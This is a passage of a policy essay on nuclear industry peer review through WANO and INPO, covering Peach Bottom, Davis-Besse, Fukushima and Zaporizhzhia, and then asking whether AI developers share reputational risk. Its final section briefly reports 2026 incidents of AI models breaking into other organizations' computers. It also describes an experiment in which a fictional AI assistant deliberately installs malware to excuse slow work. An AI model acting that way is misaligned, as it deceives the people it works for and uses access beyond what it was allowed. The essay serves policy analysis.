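Wahlström and colleagues suggest that WANO could publish some summary information and keep the details confidential. They warn against anything that looks like a ranking of the world's plants, which could lead to unhealthy competition. British Energy effectively published its own summary when it described its two corporate reviews in WANO's magazine, which the public could read online. Its account was surprisingly frank, but a company that writes its own summary can choose what to leave out.

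WANO could instead publish the date of each review and the number of findings still unresolved at the follow-up visit. Outsiders would then have some evidence of improvement without learning what any employee had said. The count would be crude, since one serious fault can matter more than ten trivial ones. Managers would also have a reason to dispute every finding at the final briefing, when the reviewers need them to agree on the facts.

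WANO's leaders have shown little interest in going this far. In World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*, the outgoing chairman, Tom Mitchell, said WANO worked best when operators could have "really open, direct, conversations with each other". His successor, José Gago, expected members to debate again whether WANO should have a higher public profile, but did not foresee a change.

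## Why operators act on a review that has no legal force

A WANO team can tell a chief executive that a plant has serious faults, but it cannot make the company correct them. Other operators want the faults corrected because of their shared stake, but the plant's owner needs another reason to pay for the work. The best evidence of what that reason might be comes from INPO, which has evaluated American plants since 1980.

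### Rees's "communitarian regulation"

*Hostages of Each Other*, by Rees, calls INPO's method "communitarian regulation" and divides it into "industrial morality" and "communal pressure". Industrial morality is roughly a shared idea of how a responsible operator behaves. INPO's standards spell out what that idea means for each job in a plant, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Communal pressure is the pressure other operators put on a member that falls short.

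Officials told Rees that before Three Mile Island, each American utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, says the utilities became a community because of the crisis itself, Bill Lee's leadership and an ultimatum that every utility had to join INPO. He adds that members helped to write the standards, and he compares an evaluation to an open-book quiz.

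INPO first tried to shame weak plants by sending its evaluation reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of these reports and found them carefully restrained. Chief executives were nervous about who might read them, so INPO's staff softened their criticism. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner and putting pressure on the owner in a private meeting (Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*).

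### Grades, directors and insurers

INPO gives each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives without their staff and shows them the grade of every plant. The Deepwater Horizon commission described the meeting in 2011, when there were 26 chief executives. About 40 per cent of plants had a 1, slightly more had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. The owner of a plant with a 4 had to explain the grade then and there. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

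One chief executive told Rees that the grades hit you "right between the eyeballs" and called the system "management by embarrassment". The other chief executives at the meeting can also offer to lend staff to a struggling plant. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about its coal plants. INPO's members have reason to praise it, but Morris at least described a specific effect on how a chief executive spends his time.

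Embarrassment won't sway a chief executive who thinks INPO's criticism is wrong. In that case, INPO can go to the company's directors, who can replace him.

Bad grades also cost operators money. American operators insure their plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a company its policyholders own. NEIL's staff can look at the grades at INPO's office, and NEIL charges less to insure plants with the best ones. The Deepwater Horizon commission calls this a "tremendous financial incentive" but does not give the size of the discount. An operator that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight, which none had ever tried to do.

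A mutual insurer spreads the cost of one company's accident over the others, which by itself would weaken that company's reason to be careful. Premiums tied to grades put some of the cost back on the company, but they do not make it pay for what other operators lose when the public turns against nuclear power.

Only the NRC can order a plant to shut down, but INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO, in its first 15 years, persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them. Those companies knew the NRC could have ordered them to do the same.

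Some improvements also pay for themselves. In 1988, for example, California began paying the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant a fixed price well above its running costs, so every extra hour of operation earned a profit. Such an owner would want to correct faults that might stop the reactor, whatever its peers thought. But Taylor and Wolak warn that high prices can also tempt an owner to keep a doubtful reactor running. In the summer of 2011, wholesale electricity in Texas reached $3,000 a megawatt-hour, while a nuclear plant's running costs were about $15.

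### Peach Bottom

Rees and others treat Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors, as the case that proved INPO's power. Zack Pate, then INPO's president, set out the history in a January 1988 letter now in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's files.

In December 1984 an INPO team found that the plant's performance was declining and told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that managers were unwilling to confront staff about poor work. Another team came earlier than usual, in December 1985, and INPO gave the plant a 5. The company's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that Pate sent the chief executive, James Everett, a special letter. In April 1986 Pate met him privately in Philadelphia. One of his complaints was that the plant had not trained its operators on control-rod mistakes at other plants, and they had just made a similar one. After another evaluation that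 October, INPO raised the grade to 4.

The NRC had little more success. In June 1986 its inspectors reported "sloppy work practices and a sense of complacency". In November its chairman met Everett to express concern, but the plant kept running.

Late that year Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control-room crews more professional. The crews resented them. The engineers complained to the company's managers about the crews' conduct, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), its regional office learned on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping on duty. A week later the NRC ordered the company to shut the one reactor that was still running. People at the plant later described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one recalled a time when everyone there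 was asleep.

Pate's letter and the NRC's notice both attribute this order to the engineers' information, although the Deepwater Horizon commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted it. INPO had been warning the company for more than two years, and a grade of 5, which the commission says triggers a shutdown, had not closed the plant. INPO had even raised the grade around the time of the sleeping, which the NRC found had lasted at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*.

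Insurance had not been enough either. In November 1984 Philadelphia Electric had told INPO to send every evaluation of its reactors to the insurer NEIL, so NEIL was entitled to see the bad reports from the start.

INPO had more influence after the shutdown. At Everett's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. Pate then told a committee of directors that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. INPO evaluated the plant again in September and gave it another 5. When INPO's team presented its findings, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

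On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the directors' committee, calling the crews' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that the company had removed or disciplined people at the plant, but nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He recommended bringing in enough senior people from outside to change the company's culture, and asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the NRC.

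When Philadelphia Electric sent the letter to the NRC, it wrote that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". But within six weeks the company had named a new president and a new head of nuclear operations, and announced that Everett would retire in April, according to the NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1988).

The timing suggests that Pate's letter mattered. Directors could hardly dismiss it as the view of an overzealous regulator, since it came from the industry's own organization. But by then the plant had been shut for nine months, and the NRC had publicly rejected the company's claim that the trouble was confined to the plant. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost of the shutdown at about $250 million, or roughly $10 million a month. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*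 gives the restart dates as May and December 1989. INPO had failed to change the company's leadership while the plant was running, and succeeded when the shutdown was costing the company money.

### What WANO can use instead

WANO can apply little of this pressure. Its members answer to regulators in about 30 countries under different laws, and no single insurer covers them all. WANO does not send its reports to regulators, so it cannot count on them to act on a warning that a company ignores. A state-owned operator may not care much about insurance premiums. WANO also has far more members than INPO, and many do not share a language, so it would struggle to recreate INPO's private meeting of 26 Americans who know one another.

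Nuclear Plant Journal reported in 2018 that after each peer review, WANO gives the plant a number that rates its overall safety against the rest of the world's plants. The number is confidential and is meant to help chief executives understand their own performance. A poor rating may worry a chief executive, but he apparently doesn't have to defend it in front of other chief executives, as INPO's members do.

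WANO can also remind its members more often. Its chief executive, Naoki Chigusa, told World Nuclear News that it had used machine learning to search old peer reviews for signs that preceded serious problems. WANO now looks for those signs in the figures it collects from reactors and sends plants feedback every quarter. The feedback makes it harder for managers to claim they did not know about a decline, though they can still fail to act on it.

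In some countries, WANO may be able to rely on a national body's reviews. WANO says it has been working with INPO, the Japanese institute JANSI and others on which of their reviews can count as equivalent to its own. An American operator's grade and insurance premium depend on the result of its INPO review. An operator in a country without a national body like INPO faces a follow-up visit after two years and the opinion of its colleagues.

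WANO has considerably raised the chance of detecting a member that neglects safety, but it can do almost nothing itself to penalize one.

### Responsible Care without inspectors

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began without outside inspections or penalties. That may help explain why its members improved no faster than other companies, as King and Lenox found. King later gave a harsher summary in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, writing that members had worse environmental records than other companies and were cutting their toxic emissions more slowly.

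The poor records could mean the worst polluters were the keenest to join, but this does not easily explain why they improved more slowly once they were members.

The Deepwater Horizon commission quotes an account of executives from leading chemical firms pressing others at industry meetings to follow the industry's codes. But executives could press only the companies they knew were not following the codes, and without inspections they mostly had to trust what companies said about their own compliance.

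King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Their evidence fits that conclusion, but the programme also had no outside inspections, so the study can't show whether the lack of sanctions or the lack of inspections did more damage.

The industry later added both. Terry Yosie, who ran Responsible Care, told The Duke Chronicle that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The association also designed a way to discipline and help companies that broke the rules. King says his more recent research suggests that these changes helped, but he is not a neutral judge, since he credits his earlier study with helping to bring them about.

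### An INPO for offshore oil

On 20 April 2010 an explosion at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. The commission that investigated the disaster recommended in January 2011 that oil companies set up a safety institute like INPO. It argued that the whole industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depended on its worst performers, which closely resembled the argument behind WANO.

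The commission noted that the government could also make companies join by requiring membership for a lease, which they need to drill in federal waters. It wanted staff inspectors to work with experts on loan from other companies, and it suggested that members report their scores to their directors and insurers.

The commission expected difficulties because oil companies used more varied technology than nuclear operators and had trade secrets that visiting inspectors might see. The companies also worried that working together on safety could expose them to antitrust claims. They were far more numerous than nuclear operators, and ranged from global corporations to small independent drillers. But the commission pointed out that nuclear utilities had also been fragmented before they founded INPO.

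The commission insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbying organization. API also wrote technical standards, and the government had adopted many of them as regulations. One industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning standards that almost every company could easily meet. The commission's chairmen told Congress that API was "culturally ill-suited" to lead a safety revolution (Graham and Reilly, 2011, *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*).

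API and other industry groups then founded the Center for Offshore Safety themselves. API was still administering it more than a decade later (Winter, 2022, *Safety first, safety always*). Membership did not become universal either. In 2016 the Center's director, Charlie Williams, said "We'd love for everybody to be a member" in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*.

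The Center helps companies develop their safety management systems, which are written procedures for identifying and controlling hazards. Federal rules already require offshore operators to have these systems and get them audited, according to *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates* (Williams, 2015). The legal force therefore comes from the government. INPO's evaluations, by contrast, come from the industry itself and use higher standards than the law requires.

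Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore safety, credits the Center with strengthening companies' safety systems and sharing lessons, but says it has fallen short in gathering data. In 2016 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government, was still calling for an independent safety organization that did no lobbying. The committee suggested that the Center could become one if every company working in the Gulf had to join, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016).

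Ellis thinks INPO is hard to copy because its members were regional utilities with little competition, nearly identical technology and no secrets to protect. This may explain why oil companies were reluctant to inspect each other. It does not explain why they let their lobbying organization run the Center, which they could have avoided whatever technology they used. Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz describe how the federal regulator endorsed API's response to the disaster, so the companies may have seen little need to go further.

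### Peer pressure and the regulator

Judging by these cases, peer pressure works only if outsiders check what a company does, senior executives at other companies learn the result, and the company faces consequences for ignoring them. It probably helps if members can open their sites without giving away trade secrets, and if the organization that judges them doesn't also lobby for them. INPO meets all these conditions, but with so few cases, nobody can tell which are essential.

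A sceptic could say that INPO works only because the NRC backs it. Peach Bottom supports this view, and so do some voluntary schemes that replaced regulation instead of adding to it. The Deepwater Horizon commission cites a 2004 programme in which an American regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks. The regulator's head ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities, the industry that created INPO, also offered a voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and federal regulators left the matter to them. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

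Lochbaum (2008) doubts that INPO's enforcement works even with the NRC behind it. INPO's standards are higher than the legal minimum, so a declining plant should fail them first and have time to recover before it breaks the law. Yet he points to Davis-Besse and other plants that declined until they had to close for a year or more. These are real failures of peer pressure, but they leave out any plants that INPO persuaded to improve in time, which outsiders would rarely hear about.

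The NRC's presence only partly explains why operators act on INPO's reviews. At Peach Bottom, the NRC's warnings worked no better than INPO's until the NRC used its power to close the plant. Operators also work to raise an INPO grade from 2 to 1, although the NRC does not require excellence. Pride and lower insurance premiums better explain that effort.

Chief executives press a careless colleague partly because the NRC might respond to an accident at his plant with new rules for all of them, as it did after Three Mile Island. Without a strong regulator, the careless operator would have less to fear and the others would have less reason to press him, though an accident could still turn the public against them all.

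WANO sends similar teams to countries with strong regulators and countries with weak ones, so comparing the two groups could help show how much peers can achieve alone. If peer pressure were enough, operators in both groups would correct about the same share of the findings. WANO's follow-up teams record how much each plant has corrected, but WANO keeps their reports confidential.

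## What the safety record, Fukushima and the war in Ukraine show

Because WANO's follow-up reports are confidential, outsiders have to judge peer review by how the plants have performed. American plants have improved a lot since INPO began evaluating them. World Nuclear News reported the figures that Jim Ellis, then INPO's president, gave the Deepwater Horizon commission in August 2010. A typical American reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum possible annual output in the 1980s and about 91 per cent by 2010. Automatic shutdowns, in which a reactor's protection system stops it after detecting a problem, had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to none at the average reactor. Workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its former level.

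Worldwide results were less impressive. In *Post-Fukushima WANO*, a talk he gave as WANO's managing director, Felgate (2011) said that plants had improved over the previous 20 years but that progress had stalled in the last five. The gap between the best and worst quarters of plants had not closed. The weakest plants may have improved as fast as the others, but peer pressure had not helped them catch up, and they are the plants other operators have most reason to worry about.

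Output has stayed high since then. The World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* reports that the world's reactors produced an average of 83.7 per cent of their maximum output in 2025. This is cruder than WANO's measure, which leaves out losses that a plant's managers can't control, such as those caused by low demand for electricity.

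### Why the figures do not isolate peer review

INPO was only one of the changes after Three Mile Island. The NRC also tightened its rules, and operators gained decades of experience with reactors that had been new in the early 1980s.

Many American reactors also got new owners. For the industry's first four decades, regulated utilities ran the plants, and most owned only one or two reactors. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Davis and Wolfram note in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2011) that ownership became more concentrated, so one company could use its best plant's methods at several others.

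Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the sales and the end of price regulation, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. Output rose too. She used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the reactors that utilities sold with the change at those they kept. For example, if the sold reactors went from six faults a year to two and the others went from six to three (invented figures), the sales would account for one of the four faults eliminated at the sold reactors, and whatever affected both groups would account for the other three.

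INPO evaluated both groups, so any effect it had would be part of the three, along with the effects of new regulations and greater experience. Hausman's result therefore doesn't count against INPO, but it shows that something other than peer review made plants safer, at least from the late 1990s. Nobody can run the same comparison on INPO or WANO, because every American operator belongs to INPO and every commercial operator in the world belongs to WANO.

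### Davis-Besse

The figures Ellis presented also measure reliability more directly than safety. Fewer automatic shutdowns probably mean less danger, since the accident at Three Mile Island began with one. But a reactor can produce plenty of electricity while a serious fault develops.

On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Cracked nozzles had leaked cooling water containing boric acid, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel liner, which was not meant to hold pressure, still held it in. The workers found the hole by chance while repairing a nozzle, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

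The corrosion had gone on for years, and *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* describes the signs that staff had missed. Boric acid and particles of corroded metal had clogged filters, and acid deposits had built up on the air coolers and the lid. An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable, and that the NRC, the plant and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up relevant experience.

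GAO called the corrosion at Davis-Besse the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had allowed the plant to delay shutting down for a nozzle inspection. In *Rapid Regulator Response*, Lochbaum (2016) recalls that on the same day in April 2002, the NRC reported how dangerous the corrosion had been and announced that Davis-Besse was one of the country's best-performing plants.

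The hole at Davis-Besse had not disrupted the reactor's operation, so it would not have reduced the plant's output or added to its automatic shutdowns. Delaying an inspection would even have increased output for a while. The case is therefore a good reason to distrust performance figures as a measure of safety. It gives little help in choosing between peer review and regulation, because both failed.

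### What reviewers looked at before Fukushima

Fukushima was the kind of accident operators founded WANO to prevent. The plant's owner, TEPCO, was a member and had hosted six WANO reviews. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) lists two at Fukushima Daiichi, one at neighbouring Fukushima Daini, two at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and one at head office.

Outside reviewers mainly criticised operations, maintenance and radiation control. TEPCO says it acted on each criticism, but that a lesson about radiation, for example, reached only the radiation staff. Some review or audit was always under way. Employees felt that follow-up checks interfered with their normal work, and they seemed to focus on avoiding criticism instead of learning from it.

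The tsunami disabled nearly all of the plant's safety equipment at once. At its newer reactors, TEPCO had put the emergency power systems in separate places, so that a single event was less likely to disable them all. It did not make this change to the older reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, apparently because many of the staff involved thought the work would be enormously expensive and unnecessary. Leaking seawater had already disabled an emergency generator at the plant in 1991.

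The Carnegie Endowment (2012) concluded that the Fukushima accident was preventable. TEPCO had not properly followed up 2008 computer simulations that pointed to a larger tsunami, and Japanese operators knew about the 1999 flood at the French plant of Blayais. Felgate also listed Blayais among the earlier warnings, along with the 2004 tsunami at Madras in India and a 2007 earthquake at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. As at Ignalina before Chernobyl, people had the information but did not make the necessary changes.

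TEPCO's explanation complicates the theory that a shared reputation makes operators careful. Its staff believed that if they announced a newly discovered risk, regulators and local people would demand excessive precautions and perhaps a long shutdown. They had some reason to think so, because in 2002 the company had admitted covering up problems found in its own inspections. The president and five other executives resigned, and by April 2003 all of TEPCO's reactors were out of service for further checks. Fear of public reaction can make an operator want to prevent an accident, but it can also make the operator reluctant to find out how likely one is. Confidential review might make it easier to admit a risk, but the public would still notice some precautions, such as a higher sea wall.

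### Stricker's admissions and the commission's changes

A few weeks after the Fukushima accident, WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, told Nature that the industry had been overconfident, according to Physics Today's summary of the interview, *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011). WANO had applied the lessons of earlier accidents to how operators ran their reactors, but not to design. Safety reviews had also often assumed that only one reactor at a site would have an accident, whereas several failed together there.

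Stricker also proposed a penalty for operators that failed to make progress on the faults WANO's reviewers had found: WANO would no longer owe them confidentiality. In June he told an IAEA conference that WANO should define what it expected of its members and follow up on those that were not fully participating (Stricker (2011), in *Lessons learned, WANO action to improve Nuclear Safety*).

Felgate reported in August 2011 that WANO had reviewed every nuclear station in the world, but 21 had missed the target of a review every six years. Some had gone 10 to 13 years between reviews. Members were supposed to send in at least one event report a year for each reactor, but they sent none for about 30 reactors. Sixty-two per cent of the most important events in 2010 were directly related to problems that operators already knew about. Felgate asked his audience whether WANO had failed.

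In October, WANO said the accident "was not a failure of WANO", though it had exposed gaps in the association's work on emergency preparedness, severe accidents, fuel storage and, to some extent, design (quoted in World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*). This position is defensible if WANO is responsible only for the subjects it had agreed to review, but much less convincing if its purpose was to protect every operator from a severe accident at any plant, as its founders had said.

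WANO's governing board had set up a commission on 30 March 2011, less than three weeks after the tsunami. Its 14 executives came from 12 countries, and Tom Mitchell of Ontario Power Generation chaired it. The commission made five recommendations:

- widen the scope of WANO's work;
- prepare a worldwide response to nuclear emergencies;
- make WANO more credible, partly by changing peer review;
- make it more visible;
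- improve the quality of its services.

WANO's members unanimously approved the post-Fukushima proposals in Shenzhen, China, on 25 October. *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2012) divides them into 12 changes. WANO's chief executive, Peter Prozesky, described their status as of 2018 in Nuclear Engineering International.

| | Before Fukushima | By 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies and severe accidents | Little attention in reviews | Part of regular reviews |
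| Used fuel stored at the plant | Little attention in reviews | Part of regular reviews |
| Design | Mostly outside reviews | Reviewers check how a plant manages its design, but do not evaluate the design itself |
| Frequency of reviews | Target of six years, which 21 stations had missed | Every four years |
| Company headquarters | Reviews at some members | At least one review at every member |
| Rating | None | From 1, the best, to 5 |

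None of the changes lifted confidentiality for operators that ignored their reviewers. In *Lessons learned WANO action to improve Nuclear Safety*, Stricker (2012) listed 15 obligations of membership, including accepting advice from other members' chief executives on the need to improve, but he listed no penalty for refusing.

The design gap has only partly closed. A review team can now check whether a plant keeps track of the assumptions behind its design, such as the largest flood it can withstand, but apparently won't judge whether the sea wall is high enough. Regulators will probably have to keep making that judgment, because visiting engineers can't redo the geology and engineering in two weeks.

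### How members responded

The response to the Fukushima accident is the clearest sign that WANO's members will act on a warning. On 17 March 2011, six days after the tsunami, WANO asked every operator to check whether its plants could cope with flooding, earthquakes and a complete loss of power. Felgate reported that WANO heard back about every commercial reactor except those at Fukushima Daiichi and Daini.

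In their frank replies, operators reported 218 gaps involving equipment needed after an earthquake that did not meet earthquake standards. Another 203 concerned emergency procedures that they had to write, revise or introduce. In 79 cases, emergency equipment was missing or didn't work. Years of peer review had not corrected these problems, but operators found them within about two months of being asked the right questions.

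Every operator had just seen what an accident in Japan could do to the industry, and national regulators were asking similar questions, so WANO doesn't deserve all the credit. Answering a questionnaire also takes little effort. Members did later do some of the work, though. In World Nuclear News' *WANO reports on post-Fukushima improvements*, Prozesky said they had made about 6,000 safety improvements worldwide and that the margin of safety was wider than before Fukushima. The count doesn't show how much the improvements reduced the risk, since one could be a new procedure and another a set of flood-proof generators.

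Some managers had still not learned to be candid. On 8 February 2012, less than a year after Fukushima, a mistake at Kori 1 in South Korea cut off the reactor's outside power. One emergency generator was out of service for maintenance, and the other failed to start. The plant had no mains or generator power for 12 minutes and no cooling for 19. The reactor was already shut down for refuelling and nothing melted, but Felgate reported that the station manager hid the event from both the regulator and the company's head office. A manager who hides a fault from his own company is unlikely to report it to WANO.

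### Zaporizhzhia

Russia's invasion of Ukraine put WANO members on opposite sides of a war. Russian and Ukrainian executives had served together on the commission after Fukushima. In March 2022 Russian forces seized Zaporizhzhia, a nuclear plant that had exchanged staff with Duke Power in WANO's early days. The plant has six reactors and is the largest in Europe, according to World Nuclear Association's *Ukraine, Russia and control of Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant* (2022).

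WANO reorganized its membership but did not split. Ukraine's plants had belonged to the Moscow Centre since 1989. On 31 March 2022, WANO's governing board approved a request from their operator, Energoatom, to move them all to the Paris Centre. *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022) lists Zaporizhzhia among the transferred plants.

The closed Chernobyl plant, which has a separate operator, also moved from WANO's Moscow Centre to Paris. The plant announced that the invasion and its own seizure had made it impossible to stay with the Moscow Centre. Its "last argument" was that the centre had never condemned Russia's actions. The plant said it would remain a WANO member and continue to exchange experience with other plants. Espreso's *Chernobyl moves from Moscow's remit to Paris'* (2022) reports that it received confirmation of the transfer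 on 6 July.

Ukrainian operators therefore still belong to the same association as the Russian state nuclear industry. They may have stayed because they value the reviews and share a stake in nuclear safety. Leaving would also have isolated them while Russia kept its place on the governing board, and might have weakened Energoatom's claim to be the operator of the Zaporizhzhia plant.

WANO had its own reason not to expel the Russians, because expelling them would have ended its access to their plants. In a 2024 foreword to the World Nuclear Power Museum's book, Mitchell, by then WANO's chairman, and its president, Nikolay Sorokin, wrote that geopolitics now affected nuclear safety and that members must act as "ONE WANO".

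Reviews of Russian plants have continued. In July 2026 a team of 13 from the Moscow Centre finished a two-week review of the *Akademik Lomonosov*, a floating nuclear plant in the Russian Arctic. World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant* (2026) quotes the state company Rosatom as saying the team found fewer faults than in 2022. The director said the findings put the plant on a par with Russia's best. The report is confidential, so outsiders have only Rosatom's account of the findings.

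It is much harder to see what WANO could do for Zaporizhzhia. A peer review starts with an invitation from the operator, and two organizations claim that role. In October 2022 Russian forces detained the plant's director, Ihor Murashov, and President Vladimir Putin decreed the plant's transfer to Russian control, which Ukraine called "null and void" (World Nuclear Association's *Ukraine*). Energoatom says it is the only legitimate operator and that nobody can restart the plant under occupation, according to Ukrinform's *Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant cannot be restarted under occupation*. It has been setting aside bonuses for employees who refuse to join the Russian company, as World Nuclear News' *Regulators back Ukraine for Zaporizhzhia ownership* reports. WANO's board made its decision six months before Putin's decree, so it was not ruling on this dispute, but accepting a Russian invitation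 now would look like taking a side.

The dispute continues. In November 2026, Russia's regulator sent a commission to the plant to consider an operating licence for Unit 3, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator considers licence for Zaporizhzhia unit 3* (2026).

The most urgent danger is the loss of outside power, which Fukushima also suffered. Zaporizhzhia's six reactors are all shut down and need less cooling than working ones, but their fuel still gives off heat. In the late summer of 2026 the plant went 18 days without outside power until a local ceasefire let engineers repair the lines (World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026)). By 27 November it was relying on emergency generators for the 28th time since the war began, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026).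 The IAEA had arranged the September ceasefire and was trying to arrange another, which would be the ninth. As an intergovernmental agency, it can negotiate with two governments at war in a way that an association of power companies can't.

Russian operators would also suffer from a severe accident at Zaporizhzhia. Rosatom is building four more floating plants and hopes to sell such plants abroad, and another disaster could put buyers off. But the Russian government decides whether to keep occupying the plant, and armies on both sides decide where to fire. The founders' argument depended on the people with a business to lose being able to reduce the risk, which they mostly can't do in a war.

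At the end of September 2026, more than 400 people from 38 countries attended WANO's general meeting in Tokyo, with TEPCO among the hosts. World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026) describes discussions of plant performance, AI and new types of reactor, but does not mention Zaporizhzhia. The subject may well have come up in private, but WANO seems to have kept its members together partly by leaving public discussion of the war to others.

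### What the record can and cannot prove

Operators inspect each other's plants and share warnings, and they have continued even while two members' countries have been at war. Severe accidents are too rare for us to tell from the record whether this has made them less likely. About 430 reactors ran for the 22 years between WANO's founding and Fukushima, or roughly 9,500 reactor-years. The IAEA advisers' target was one severe accident in 10,000 reactor-years. At exactly that rate, we would expect about one severe accident in this period, and there was one if Fukushima is counted as a single accident.

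Suppose that without WANO the risk would have been twice as high, with two accidents expected instead of one. The chance of seeing exactly one accident would then be about 27 per cent without WANO and 37 per cent with it. These figures are so close that a single accident is very weak evidence of whether WANO reduced the risk. Fukushima does show that a plant can go through several peer reviews with a fatal weakness that nobody has asked the reviewers to look for.

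WANO could use the figures it collects each quarter to test whether peer review reduces smaller faults. It could compare plants that have just had a review with similar plants still waiting for one. If the reviewed plants regularly had fewer faults over the next year, peer review would be the likely reason, provided that WANO had not moved troubled plants up the schedule. WANO could publish the average difference without naming any plant.

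## Whether AI developers are harmed by each other's accidents

WANO's founders assumed that an accident at one plant would harm every operator, and that the harm would be large enough for each operator to benefit from making the others safer. Frontier AI developers have had no accident on the scale of Chernobyl that could test these two assumptions. Some evidence comes from experiments on how people judge AI systems, and from incidents in 2026 in which models from four leading developers broke into other organizations' computers.

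### Does one system's failure discredit the others?

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, on whether people who hear about one AI system's mistake expect other systems to make it too. In one study, 205 people read an article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely a different algorithm or person was to make mistakes in the same job in Kentucky. The ratings averaged 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about as large in a nationally representative sample and among people with a background in technology.

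Participants in another of the studies thought algorithms doing a job were more alike than people doing it, which may explain the gap. When the researchers told some participants that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had little in common, the rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was no longer reliably different from the rating for a person. An AI developer could similarly tell its customers that its models have little in common with other developers' models. But customers might not believe a company with something to sell, and frontier developers train their models in broadly similar ways.

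Longoni and colleagues also told 299 people about a mistake in calculating unemployment benefits and blamed it on an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants rated the chance of a similar mistake at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. An AI developer is a brand that sells something like an algorithm, so the damage an accident does to its rivals may depend on whether people remember it as a failure by one company, such as OpenAI, or a failure of AI in general.

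Everyone in these studies read about a failure, so the ratings don't show how much a failure lowered people's opinion of the second system. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included a comparison with normal behaviour. In one of its two experiments, 684 Americans read about an office assistant called Ezal, which was an AI in some versions and a human in others. Ezal either installed ordinary software or deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind at work. Participants then rated how likely Ezal, AIs in general and humans in general were to behave immorally. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

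| | Ezal behaved normally | Ezal misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| Ezal, as an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Ezal, as a human | 2.70 | 5.58 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

When an AI named Ezal misbehaved, participants' opinion of all AIs changed about two-fifths as much as their opinion of Ezal. A human's misconduct barely changed their opinion of humans in general. The researchers call this a double standard, but AIs started with a better reputation than humans and so had more to lose. Even after reading about Ezal's misconduct, participants thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally.

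Their other experiment, with 720 participants, used narrower groups. A chatbot's misconduct hurt the reputation of chatbot assistants about as much as a human assistant's misconduct hurt the reputation of human assistants. People may therefore be judging AIs much as they judge any group whose members seem alike.

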